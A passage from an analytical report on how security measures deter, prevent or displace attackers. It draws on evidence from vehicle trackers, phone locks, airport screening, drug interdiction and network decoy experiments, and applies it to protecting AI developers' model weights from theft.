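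The Mexican programme gradually became a mixture of the two. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Thieves could not tell who had paid. Theft of protected cars was 51% lower in their first year on the road and 44% lower in their second. The thieves may not have known that the service could lapse, or a 60% chance of meeting a working tracker may have deterred them almost as much as a certainty.

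### Engine immobilisers

Electronic immobilisers, which stop a car's engine from starting without a coded key, spread during the same years as LoJack. In 1986, General Motors began fitting them to models that thieves favoured. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, compared these models with similar ones that did not have immobilisers. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, annual thefts per 1,000 new cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 for models with immobilisers and from 4.5 to 4.3 for those without.

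Farrell credits immobilisers with all of an 80% decline in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. Some earlier researchers had concluded that immobilisers arrived too late, or in too few cars, to explain so much. If he is right, immobilisers may also explain some of the fall in theft that Ayres and Levitt attributed to LoJack, but only if immobilisers spread faster in cities with LoJack than in cities without it.

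Unlike a tracker, an immobiliser can reduce theft without deterring anyone, because it makes attempts fail. British evidence helps separate the two effects. Attempted thefts also fell in Britain, but later than completed ones, which suggests that thieves kept trying for a while before they gave up. Joyriding almost disappeared, while professional theft for resale or parts did not. This fits the idea of an attack threshold, since a joyrider has much less to gain than someone who can sell the car.

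Immobilisers displaced some theft too. As General Motors and Ford protected the models most at risk of theft, theft rates for Chryslers and Hondas rose. In a study that Farrell discusses, van Ours and Vollaard attributed at least 60% of the fall in Dutch car theft to immobilisers, or 40% after allowing for displacement. Farrell thinks the long-term effect was larger, because thieves run out of unprotected cars as the older ones leave the road.

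### Locks on stolen phones

LoJack made stealing a car riskier, and immobilisers made it harder. Phone manufacturers tried to remove the reward, an approach called benefit denial. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which prevents anyone from erasing an iPhone and setting it up again without the owner's password. A thief can still snatch the phone as easily as before, but should find it harder to sell.

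Early figures showed phone thefts falling after kill switches were introduced. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015) reports that thefts and robberies of iPhones in San Francisco fell by 40% between 2013 and 2014. In New York, iPhone thefts fell by 25% and all smartphone thefts by 16%. In London, smartphone thefts from people fell by 40% in a year. Law enforcement officials who had campaigned for the locks said the figures proved the locks worked.

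The figures are weaker evidence than the officials claimed. All thefts and robberies in San Francisco fell by 22% in the same period, and those involving smartphones of any kind fell by 27%. If iPhone thefts followed the city's general trend, the lock or some other cause specific to iPhones would account for the remaining 18 percentage points of their decline. Apple did not turn the lock on by default until September 2014, as PYMNTS notes, so many iPhones were unprotected for most of the period.

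Optional locks could still have had a large effect. A thief cannot tell from the outside whether a phone's lock is on, so owners who used the lock may have protected those who did not, just as LoJack buyers protected their neighbours.

### What a locked phone is still worth

Phone theft in London later rose again. The Independent's *Stop releasing phone thieves who reoffend, Met police chief urges courts* gives police figures that add up to about 67,000 thefts and robberies in 2023. The total rose to 81,365 in 2024, then fell to 71,391 in 2025.

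More recent figures are lower. The National's *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (2026) reports 55,797 thefts in the year to August 2026, down about 22% from 71,979 the year before. But phone theft remains common. The National's *London phone theft crackdown leads to 700 arrests* (2026) counts 3,963 thefts in August 2026, the lowest for that month since 2022, when there were 3,311.

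Locks did not prevent this rise because stolen phones still had other uses. In *Phone thieves are losing their grip on London*, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, describes a trade worth £50m a year, with middlemen who unlock phones, break them up for parts or sell them abroad. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues*, 80% of the stolen phones that reconnected to a network did so overseas, most often in Algeria and then China. Many could still use cloud services.

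One gang sent up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in 2024 and 2025. The National reports that street thieves received $400 for each phone and that some phones later sold for as much as $5,000. Thieves particularly wanted iPhones, which made up about 80% of stolen phones but only 46% of British sales, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Android zahodí, iPhone ukradnou*. The report describes a thief who snatched a Samsung phone, looked at it and threw it on the ground. Even with Activation Lock, iPhones kept enough value to be the better target.

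In the attack calculation, B is the value of the best use still open to the thief. Suppose a phone would sell for $400 in working order, $150 as parts and nothing otherwise. A lock that prevents resale as a working phone reduces B to $150, and reducing it to zero would require making the parts useless too. Likewise, locking model weights to particular hardware would reduce B, but not to zero, if a thief could still learn something valuable from the files.

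Partly reducing the reward for theft may not be enough when thieves have little fear of punishment. Sky News' *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves* (2026) reports that London's police identified and dealt with a suspect in only 0.9% of cases of theft from the person in the previous year. If this was also the chance of capture for each stolen phone, and the thief had no other costs, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing about $44,000 to cancel out a reward of $400. If the reward fell to $150, the penalty would still have to be nearly $17,000.

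Apple has since tightened its locks worldwide and agreed to share data on stolen phones with the police. In *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, published in June 2026, the Metropolitan Police say that a significant number of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated. They report 14,000 fewer phone thefts in the year to May 2026, a fall of 18%. However, TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference* notes that thefts were already falling before Apple's update and that the police had started using drones, electric bikes and facial recognition.

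Differences within London also suggest that policing mattered. Between January and May 2026, phone thefts fell by 45.8% in Westminster, where the police had concentrated their efforts, and by 20.6% across London, which implies a fall of only about 10% outside Westminster. Better locks alone probably don't explain this difference, because they should lower a phone's value wherever it is stolen. The fall outside Westminster also suggests that thieves did not move from there to other parts of London in large numbers, though some may have.

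Some criminals have changed their methods instead. The National reports that they now pose as trusted organisations to trick owners into giving up their passwords, or threaten them until they do. One suspect had wrapped six phones in foil, which blocks tracking signals. Stronger locks have made the owner's password more valuable, and criminals who get it by fraud or threats can still profit.

### Spending too little or too much on security

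A company deciding how much to spend on security will mostly consider its own losses. Ayres and Levitt's results suggest that companies will therefore spend too little when their security also protects others. If thieves instead move to other targets, companies can spend too much, because each pays to become a harder target than its neighbours.

Suppose two AI developers are each considering a $2m security measure. The table gives invented figures for two cases, on the assumption that the effects of the two measures add up.

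| Effect of the measure | Saving to the buyer | Effect on the other developer | Is it worth buying alone? | Result for each if both buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deters attacks on both | $1.5m | Saves $1.5m | No | Gains $1m |
| Moves attacks to the other | $3m | Costs $2.5m | Yes | Loses $1.5m |

When the measure deters attacks on both developers, neither buys it, although both would be better off if both did. When it only moves attacks from one developer to the other, both buy it and end up worse off than if neither had. A developer that dropped it alone would save $2m but lose $3m, so both keep it.

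Neither LoJack study involved AI developers, so applying the results to them requires some guesswork. A developer's internal security is like a hidden tracker in that outsiders can see little of it. If a criminal group hears that one company has caught several intruders, it may expect similar defences at the others. But there are only a few leading developers, and attackers may learn which is weakest by comparing their public commitments and testing their systems, much as Mexican thieves learned from Ford's advertisements which cars had trackers.

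How one company's security affects other developers also depends on what attackers want. If they want only that company's newest AI model, its security neither protects other developers much nor sends many attackers to them. Mexican car thieves were less selective, since they apparently wanted parts for particular car models but would steal those cars in another state.

Even if security mainly shifts attacks to other developers, developers may not spend too much on it overall, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public. A developer could spend too much on looking harder to attack than its rivals and too little on measures that would help protect every developer's models. A common minimum standard would reduce the number of easy targets, as immobilisers did once most cars had them. It would help less if it didn't cover foreign developers with equally attractive models.

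Somebody has to pay for measures that deter attacks on everyone. Insurers or governments could subsidise them, as Ayres and Levitt suggested for LoJack. Customers may not pay, even when the protection is visible. Ford cancelled its programme in 2006 to cut costs, and Gonzalez-Navarro found that the trackers had not increased the market share of the models that carried them. The Mexican LoJack company then began selling trackers to any driver, so thieves could no longer identify protected cars by their model. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to reduce theft more generally, but his data end in 2004, so he could not test it.

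## Airport screening, drug interdiction and attackers with unknown motives

Many people steal cars and phones, mostly for money. Terrorists attack far less often, and outsiders may misjudge their motives. Some intruders at an AI developer might behave like thieves, while others might want attention or revenge.

*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) divides government measures against terrorism into two kinds. Defensive measures raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success (C and p in the attack inequality), while offensive measures aim to capture or kill the attackers. Companies can take only defensive measures, so airport screening is a closer comparison for them than air strikes.

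### Metal detectors and embassy walls

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Every passenger could see them, so hijackers must have known about them. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings took place afterwards. His finding did not show what the would-be hijackers did instead.

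*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyses quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks between 1968 and 1988. It examines each type of attack separately, including hijackings, kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside hostage.

Their method combines two statistical techniques. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, so it can detect whether a rise in one tends to follow a fall in another. Intervention analysis adds a variable that switches on when a policy begins. A simplified equation for hijackings might be

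H(t) = a + b·H(t−1) + c·A(t−1) + d·M(t) + error

H(t) is the number of hijackings in a quarter, and H(t−1) and A(t−1) are the previous quarter's hijackings and assassinations. M is 0 before airports installed metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so d measures their immediate effect. The long-run effect can be larger, because fewer hijackings in one quarter also lower the prediction for the next. With invented values of b = 0.5, c = 0 and d = −5, there would be 5 fewer hijackings in the first quarter, 7.5 fewer in the second and eventually 10 fewer. A similar equation for each other type of attack shows whether that type rose or fell when airports installed the detectors.

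| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, diplomatic incidents | Barricade missions, kidnappings, assassinations |
| Fortified embassies (long run) | Barricade missions | Assassinations |
| Two American laws in 1984 and the 1986 raid on Libya | No noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests | |

Prevention could explain part of the fall in hijackings, since guards can arrest an armed hijacker at the gate. The rise in other attacks is better evidence of deterrence because it suggests that some groups gave up on hijacking and planned something else, much as Mexican car thieves looked for the same models in states without trackers. But nearly all the evidence on metal detectors comes from a single change in 1973. The method accounts for earlier patterns in the attacks, but it cannot rule out that another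 event around that time made kidnapping or assassination more attractive.

Displacement can also make the remaining attacks worse. The US National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers targeted people instead of fortified buildings. There may have been fewer recorded incidents, but the harm to people was greater. An AI developer could have a similar problem if attackers who could not get into its network threatened its staff instead.

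The laws and the raid on Libya, which tried to deter by punishment, did worse than the metal detectors. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier compared four policies and found metal detectors the most successful. These results favour denial, although the comparison is uneven. Metal detectors operated every day against one kind of attack, while the raid was a single event meant to discourage many kinds.

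Few other counterterrorism policies have evidence even this good. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada, a government department, found almost no high-quality evaluations, and found that some measures may have increased terrorism. The review reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but its conclusions about displacement are more tentative. CrimeSolutions, an American government website that rates research on crime, lists airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

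### How much risk drug smugglers accept

Research on drug smugglers can show how attackers respond as a defence gradually improves, which the hijacking studies cannot do because metal detectors were either present or absent. Anthony (2004), in *A calibrated model of the psychology of deterrence*, used interviews with prisoners to estimate how many smugglers would continue at each level of risk, then compared the results with records of real operations.

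In 1989, a team working for the US Customs Service interviewed 112 people in American prisons for drug offences, who had smuggled drugs an average of about six times each. The interviewers asked what chance of capture would make them stop, and offered five answers: 1 in 10, 1 in 5, 2 in 5, 4 in 5 or every time. They then asked the same question for capture and conviction, and then for capture, conviction and prison. The prisoners answered first for themselves and then for a former associate in the business.

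The interviewers thought that the answers about associates better represented active smugglers, because some prisoners said they had underestimated the risks before their arrest. Anthony fitted this formula to the answers:

W = 1 when P is at or below P₀

W = (P₀ / P)^1.029 when P is above P₀

W is the share of smugglers willing to continue, P is the chance of interception, and P₀ is the threshold below which smugglers ignore the risk. The exponent is close to 1, so above the threshold, doubling the chance of interception roughly halves the share willing to continue. The threshold depends on the consequences. It was 2.1% for prisoners thinking about their own imprisonment, 5.4% for associates facing prison and 7.8% for associates facing capture alone.

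The table compares the formula with what 92 prisoners said about associates who faced prison.

| Chance of capture | Associates who would continue | Share | Share predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 49 | 53% | 53% |
| 1 in 5 | 22 | 24% | 26% |
| 2 in 5 | 9 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 in 5 | 6 | 7% | 6% |

The formula fits these answers well, but the thresholds are less certain than the fit suggests. All of them are below 10%, the lowest risk the interviewers offered, so Anthony had to extend the curve beyond the data to estimate them.

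The formula also implies that about 5% of associates would smuggle even if they were certain to go to prison. Some prisoners explained that they had received bonuses in advance, which supported their families better than the wages they could have earned during their time in prison. Because they were paid whether or not they succeeded, lowering the chance of success could not remove their reward.

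The number of captures also barely changes as enforcement improves. Suppose 1,000 smugglers follow the curve for associates facing prison. At a 10% risk of capture, about 530 of them try, the police catch 53 and 477 get through. At a 40% risk, about 127 try, the police catch 51 and 76 get through. An AI developer that catches as many intruders as it did the year before might conclude that its new security had achieved nothing, even though successful intrusions had fallen by more than 80%.

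The best test of the formula came from Peru, where smugglers flew partly processed cocaine to Colombia. Anthony measured their willingness to fly by the share of available cocaine they put on planes. This share measures attempts, so a fall in the share is evidence of deterrence.

In late 1991 and early 1992 the Peruvian air force often fired on smugglers' planes, and traffic fell. The United States stopped helping with detection after the Peruvians mistakenly fired on an American military plane and killed a crew member. The operation resumed in 1993 under rules meant to prevent deaths, so Peruvian pilots typically destroyed planes on the ground after the crews had escaped. During this period, smugglers moved almost all the available cocaine by air. From March 1995 the air force could again shoot planes down, and traffic collapsed. Traffic fell both times smugglers faced lethal force and recovered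 in between, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

The formula predicted the size of the fall less accurately. In the first nine months of the 1995 policy, smugglers faced a 14% chance of interception, and 26% of them continued. With Anthony's average risk threshold for lethal force, 1.2%, the formula predicts that only about 8% would continue. He attributes the gap to averaging over months when traffic was still falling, and the formula fits the later periods better.

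Many smugglers probably changed their route or method before they considered giving up. In interviews, answers about changing location or method followed the same curve as those about giving up, but with risk thresholds about half as high. An operation around Puerto Rico in 1996 roughly doubled the share of drugs seized, to nearly 30%, and the eastern Caribbean's share of all trafficking fell from 38% to 23%. Coca growing also moved, and *Empirical modelling of narcotics trafficking from farm gate to street* (2004) attributes its concentration in Colombia partly to the success of the flight ban in Peru.

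Organisers can also pay people to accept more risk. Pilots on the Peruvian route charged about $20,000 when they expected no opposition, $60,000 when they expected a non-lethal interception, and $200,000 when there was a small chance of being shot down. Once that chance exceeded a few per cent, few would fly even for $2m. The interviews suggest that the necessary fee rises with the square of the risk. If dishonest employees behaved like smugglers, someone who would copy a model's weights for $1m at a 5% risk of arrest would want $4m at a 10% risk. Monitoring staff would then raise C for the organiser, although a rich government could still pay.

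The risk thresholds are hard to apply to AI developers. Smugglers who failed could lose their freedom or their lives, so these operations combined denial with punishment. Anthony had no data on smugglers who risked only their drugs and vehicle, and could only place their threshold between 13% and 100%. A criminal group that fails to break into a foreign company's network may lose only some time and a few software tools, so its threshold would be in or beyond this range.

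The interviews have other weaknesses. The prisoners were answering hypothetical questions, and just over half of those selected declined to take part. Anthony also excluded one of the six sets of answers from the fit because it did not follow the pattern.

Other estimates of the threshold are much higher. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites an estimate that a risk of punishment has little effect on ordinary crime until it reaches about 30%. Thompson (2021), in *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, estimated that radiation scanners at borders would begin to deter nuclear smugglers when the perceived chance of capture reached about 40%, and would deter all of them at about 70%. These smugglers stood to gain an estimated two to five times what they would lose by going to prison. But Thompson's figures come mostly from a psychological model of how people weigh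 gains and losses. Of 56 real cases, only nine might have involved smugglers who knowingly took a high risk, and all nine had other possible explanations.

The same psychological model predicts that it takes a much greater risk to make an active smuggler stop than to discourage a newcomer. If this is true of computer intruders, security will deter inexperienced groups more easily than those that have already succeeded elsewhere.

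### Can anyone deter a terrorist?

Smugglers usually want to survive and make money. Sceptics argue that terrorists are different, because a group without territory has no cities for a government to threaten, and the threat of death does not deter a bomber who plans to die. Lowther (2013), in *Thinking about Deterrence*, accepts that some non-state actors may be impossible to deter. Tyler goes further and says that weighing costs against benefits does not usually drive or inhibit terrorism. He considers perceived injustice more important, though he admits that the research is not well developed.

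Other researchers, including Trager and Zagorcheva, and Morral and Jackson of RAND, think deterrence can work because terrorists plan their attacks, have scarce resources and dislike failure. Enders similarly compares terrorist groups to businesses that switch methods when one becomes more expensive.

The sceptics' argument is much stronger against deterrence by punishment than against deterrence by denial, which only requires attackers to care whether they succeed. A bomber who wants to die on a crowded plane may still not want to die at a security gate, and the group that trained the bomber would lose a recruit and gain nothing.

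A terrorist attack also usually involves people who do not plan to die. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) describes how researchers have divided terrorism into recruitment, financing, training, buying weapons, planning and the attack itself. A financier or weapons supplier may be easier to deter than the bomber. Similarly, someone who steals model weights from an AI developer may need a buyer and a supplier of computers, and these people could be easier to deter than the thief.

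Sin also distinguishes deterring terrorism as a tactic from deterring it as a strategy. A group changes tactics if it gives up hijacking for kidnapping, and strategy if it turns to peaceful politics. This distinction removes much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics. Metal detectors seem to have deterred hijacking, as the optimists would expect, but groups turned to other attacks, which is consistent with the sceptics' view that security does not change what terrorists want. Similarly, an AI developer can hope to discourage particular ways of stealing its model without making anyone want the model less.

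Motive also affects whether ordinary crime can be deterred. Tyler reports that deterrence works for economic crimes such as burglary, but not for crimes that express a feeling or happen in the heat of the moment. An employee with a grudge may belong in the second group.

### When the defender does not know what attackers want

A developer has to choose its defences before it knows who will attack or why. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models this problem as a game. The defender divides its resources among several targets, which determines the probability p that an attack on each would succeed. The attacker sees the allocation and chooses the target with the highest pB, where B is the attacker's benefit from success. The defender knows its own possible losses but has only a probability distribution for B at each target.

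One result is that a defender can protect a target too well. Suppose a developer holds an old model, whose theft would cost it $10m, and a new model, whose theft would cost it $100m. An attacker has a 10% chance of stealing the old model and a 20% chance of stealing the new one. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker values both models equally and a 50% chance that the attacker values the new one four times as much. Either way, the attacker will choose the new model, so the developer's expected loss is $20m.

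Now suppose the developer relaxes its protection of the old model until an attack on it has a 30% chance of success. An attacker who values both models equally will choose the old one, while the other kind of attacker will still choose the new one. The expected loss falls to $11.5m, even if the developer saves nothing by relaxing its security. Some successful attacks can therefore be a sign that a defensive strategy is working. Bier (2005), an earlier account also called *Choosing What to Protect*, makes a similar suggestion about occasional small or moderate attacks.

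This example assumes the attacker will always attack something. If security on both models were strong enough to deter the attacker, relaxing it on the old one could lead to an attack. The harm to the public might also be much greater than the developer's $10m loss.

Leaving a target undefended can also be the best choice. This is most likely when the defender's budget is limited and its targets differ greatly in value, but it can also happen when there are many similar targets. Suppose a $1m measure would cut an attack's chance of success from 20% to 10%, and a theft would cost $100m. If an attack on this target were certain, the measure would save $10m on average. If the attacker were equally likely to choose any of 50 such targets, it would save only $200,000 on average, less than its price. Bier concludes that defenders should concentrate on a few attractive targets or make attacks more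 costly everywhere. An AI company may have thousands of computers but keep its weights on relatively few, so it can concentrate its protection there.

Bier also lets the attacker do nothing if no attack is worthwhile, so better security can deter an attack as well as redirect it. Raising the attacker's costs makes security a better investment when those costs are low, because a little more security may then be enough to make the attacker give up. When the costs are already high, attacks are rare and there are few left for extra security to prevent. For this reason, countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

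Bier and colleagues find that a defender should make its choice of defences public. A defender whose defences are visible can still choose the arrangement it would have chosen in secret, or it can choose one that steers attackers elsewhere. In their model, a defender that has divided its resources sensibly is therefore never worse off for making its defences public, though one that has protected the wrong targets may prefer secrecy.

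The result depends on assumptions that may not apply to AI developers. In the model, attackers know what every target is worth to them, but a real intruder may not know which computers hold the weights, and unusually heavy protection could reveal which ones do. The model also leaves out the risk that a detailed announcement helps attackers, which is another reason to keep announcements general.

Secrecy about the details can also help, as it did with LoJack. A government that cannot put an armed air marshal on every flight can announce that it uses marshals but keep secret which flights they are on.

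Publicity may have only a temporary effect if the defence is weak. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences at first. Drivers later realised that the chance of arrest was still low, and offending returned to its earlier level. If an AI developer exaggerated its security, its claims could likewise stop deterring attackers who kept testing its defences.

Attackers in Bier's model choose whether and where to attack, but not how hard to try. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* lets them choose their effort too, and finds that better defences can make them try less hard, or try harder to compensate for the lower chance of success. Better defences may therefore deter weak attackers while making the remaining ones more dangerous.

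### A hundred potential attackers

A hypothetical example shows how much these unknown motives can matter. Suppose 100 groups are considering stealing a developer's model, and each faces the costs from the earlier example. A better defence reduces the chance of success from 20% to 10%, which raises the value above which an attack is worthwhile from $27.5m to $55m. Sixty groups value the model below $27.5m, 25 value it at $40m and 15 value it at $200m.

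Before the improvement, 40 groups attack and eight of them succeed on average. Afterwards, only the 15 most motivated groups attack, and 1.5 succeed. If none of the groups had heard about the new defence, all 40 would still have attacked and four would have succeeded. Prevention alone would therefore have stopped four of the 6.5 thefts that the developer avoids, and deterrence stops the other 2.5.

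Those shares depend on the order of the calculation. If deterrence is counted first, at the original 20% chance of success, deterring the 25 groups avoids five thefts and the lower chance of success avoids only another 1.5. Both divisions are valid, because the better defence might also have stopped the attempts that were deterred. The total is 6.5 either way.

The developer could easily be mistaken about the 25 groups. The table shows two ways in which they might differ from its assumptions.

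| What the 25 groups want | Attempts before | Attempts after | Expected thefts before | Expected thefts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, worth $40m to them | 40 | 15 | 8 | 1.5 |
| The model, worth $60m to them | 40 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| The model, worth $40m, or $3m of publicity if they fail | 40 | 40 | 8 | 4 |

If the 25 groups value the model at $60m, that is above the new threshold, so nobody is deterred. But a small further improvement that reduced the chance of success from 10% to 9% would raise the threshold to about $61m, and all 25 would give up. Expected thefts would fall from 4 to 1.35, whereas prevention alone would reduce them to 3.6. The same improvement would deter nobody if the 25 groups valued the model at $40m, because they would already have stopped.

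Publicity changes the calculation because failure also has a reward. If F is the value of a failed attempt, an attack is worthwhile when

pB + (1 − p)F > C + qS

A group that values the model at $40m and the publicity from a failed attempt at $3m still attacks when its chance of success is 10%. It expects to gain $4m from theft and $2.7m from publicity, and the total of $6.7m exceeds its expected cost of $5.5m. If the group valued a failed attempt at more than $5.5m, and success at least as much, no reduction in its chance of success would deter it.

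Some hackers may even prefer a difficult target. Bier notes that they take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, such as those of the American defence department. If halving the chance of success doubled the prestige of succeeding, pB would stay the same and the better defence would deter none of them.

When attackers' motives are unknown, it is harder for a developer to decide whether to announce failed intrusions. An announcement could discourage thieves by showing them that the defences work, but it could also reward a group that wants attention. The developer could publish the number of attempts it has stopped without naming the groups responsible, which would still inform thieves but give attention-seekers less publicity.

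## Experiments with decoys in computer networks

A decoy is a fake computer, account or file that a defender places among real ones. It has no legitimate use, so anyone who accesses it is probably an intruder, and the defender can set it to raise an alarm. Researchers can add decoys to a copy of a network, or tell attackers about them, while keeping everything else the same. Nobody had this control over both the defence and attackers' knowledge of it in the studies of hijackers and smugglers.

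### One team, four attacks

In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) of the US National Security Agency reviews several experiments that she and her colleagues ran. The first was a case study of a three-person red team, a group of professionals who look for a network's weaknesses by attacking it with permission. The team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart, and thought aloud while doing so.

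| Attack | Were there decoys? | What the researchers told the team | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Nothing about decoys | 83% of the team's break-in attempts hit decoys, which made up 19% of the machines |
| Second | Yes | That there were decoys | The team grew cautious and avoided the weakest-looking machines, but could not identify the decoys |
| Third | No | That there were decoys | The team spent a lot of time looking for decoys and confidently labelled real machines as fake |
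| Fourth | Yes | How the decoys worked | The team avoided setting off alarms, but only by working more slowly |

In the second attack, the team avoided real machines as well as decoys because it could not tell them apart, much as hidden car trackers also protected cars without them. The third attack suggests that believing decoys are present can slow attackers even when there are none. However, the experiment had a single team and no comparison group, and the team had already learned from the earlier attacks that decoys could fool it.

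### The Tularosa study

The researchers then ran a much larger experiment. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes its design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results. A total of 139 professionals took part, but the analysis covers only 123, mainly because two sessions went wrong. The participants had worked in computer security for an average of eight years.

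Each participant spent a day alone attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the researchers added 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did but could not be broken into. They also warned two groups that "There may be deception on the network", without saying what kind. One group had both decoys and a warning, one had only decoys, one had only a warning, and one had neither.

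The researchers instructed participants to act as a skilled group that already had a foothold in the network, and to gather as much useful information as they could without spoiling later operations. Because the task had no single goal, the researchers had no single measure of success. They recorded keystrokes, screens, network traffic and written reports to judge how far each person got and how much effort went into attacking decoys.

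| Measure | Neither | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins reported, per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attempts on real machines through one well-known flaw, per person | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Decoys hindered the attackers. Participants who faced them reported significantly fewer successes and sent 25% less data to real machines. More than half of their commands that contained a network address targeted decoys. All of these participants set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. The number who took files fell from 13 to 6, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

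Some of the delay occurred because the decoys doubled the number of machines to examine. Ferguson-Walter accepts this, but points out that decoys would have the same effect in a real network. She also describes a separate experiment, the Moonraker study, that used other kinds of deception on computer specialists. Fewer of the specialists who faced deception completed their task, and those who did took longer.

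Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys and a warning together had the greatest effect. This is true when each group is compared with the group that had neither, but it does not show that the warning made the decoys more effective. The evidence for that would be the difference between the last two columns of the table, which is small for reported break-ins and stolen files.

Other comparisons between these two groups are hard to interpret. Participants who had been warned used the most popular attack tool against twice as many decoys, and set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21. The researchers think they were looking for the deception, and one participant reported wasting a lot of time that way. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. The researchers take this to mean that the warning slowed their progress,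 though it could also mean that they were better at avoiding decoys. The researchers tested many measures and left out comparisons that were not statistically significant, so a few of the differences they report may be due to chance.

### A warning with no decoys behind it

The group that received a warning but had no decoys is the most relevant to deterrence, because any effect must have come from what participants believed. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on this group. However, some participants blamed imaginary defences for their failures. One described the network as "filled with deception" and claimed to have spent most of the day on false trails.

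The study was too small to show whether the warning alone prevented many thefts or none. Four of the 28 participants given only a warning took valuable files (14%), compared with nine of the 35 given neither a warning nor decoys (26%). A rough 95% range for the difference runs from a fall of 31 percentage points to a rise of 8.

Many participants may also not have believed the warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues scored from 1 to 5 how strongly participants believed that deception was present. The average was 3.2 with a warning and 2.6 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Decoys made a larger difference, raising the average from 2.2 to 3.6, so what participants saw on the network apparently affected their beliefs more than what the researchers told them.

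Ferguson-Walter (2020), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, attributes this to the simulated network being too tidy. Real networks are full of mistakes and odd settings that a suspicious intruder could mistake for traps. This might explain why the false warning seemed to work in the case study, which used a real network, but nobody has tested it with a large group. The wording may also have mattered, because the researchers told the three-person team specifically about decoys, while the word "deception" could mean almost anything.

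### Attackers who could not say no

The researchers recruited participants through contracts and paid them to attack. Participants could not refuse, choose an easier company or leave after an hour, so the number of attackers was fixed in advance. The study can show that decoys lower an attacker's chance of success and raise the cost of an attack (p and C in the attack inequality), but not whether either change would have stopped anyone from attacking.

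Participants also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and nobody was defending the network. A real intruder who triggered an alarm within 12 minutes might lose access, and someone who expected this might not attack at all. The time limit, on the other hand, could have made participants less careful than usual. More than half said their assignments usually lasted at least a week, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers often choose how long to continue.

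An experiment could measure deterrence by letting participants choose whether to attack. Researchers could pay participants for each valuable file they obtained, charge them for each attempt, and let them keep a fixed fee if they declined to attack. They could then warn a random half of the participants about decoys on one network and give everyone the option of attacking a second network. If the warned participants made fewer total attempts than the others, that would be evidence of deterrence. If they shifted their attempts to the second network, that would be evidence of displacement.

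On the second day of the Tularosa study, participants attacked a similar network under different conditions so that the researchers could learn whether suspicion carried over from one network to another. This matters for AI developers because an intruder who met decoys at one company might be warier at the next. In her 2022 review, Ferguson-Walter said she and her colleagues were still analysing the second day's data.

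### Human biases and AI attackers

Some participants kept returning to a decoy because they had already spent time on it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost fallacy. Others decided early that a machine was real or fake and looked only for evidence that they were right. Ferguson-Walter found the fewest signs of such biases in the written reports of the group with neither decoys nor a warning, and the most in those of the group with both.

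These biases help a defender delay and detect intruders, but they could weaken deterrence because an intruder who cannot abandon a decoy wastes time without giving up. Decoys work best as traps for intruders who stay, so a developer that mainly wants to catch intruders may prefer to say nothing about its decoys.

It is also unclear how suspicion affects attackers' confidence. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, a 2021 paper that draws on the Tularosa study, reports that participants who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. But Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that, among participants who faced decoys without a warning, those who suspected deception reported less self-doubt. They may have been relieved to have something to blame other than their own skills.

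More recently, *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) simulated whether an attacker will engage with a decoy, based on factors such as the attacker's scepticism and experience and the decoy's realism. With settings meant to resemble the Tularosa participants who faced decoys without a warning, 99.99% of simulated attackers engaged. The paper describes this as consistent with the Tularosa results. However, those participants had been paid to attack, so the match is weak evidence of how many real attackers would decline to engage. Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026) say in *Beyond Guesswork* that methods for measuring whether deception works are still underdeveloped, even though generative AI is making convincing traps easier to create.

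The results for people may not apply to AI agents, which are programs that can carry out an attack with little supervision. A decoy that looks exactly like a real machine could fool an agent as easily as a person, and would still raise an alarm. But an agent does not get tired, and its operator may not care if a decoy wastes hours of its time, especially if many copies are running at once. An agent trained on human writing might or might not share the human biases that make decoys effective.

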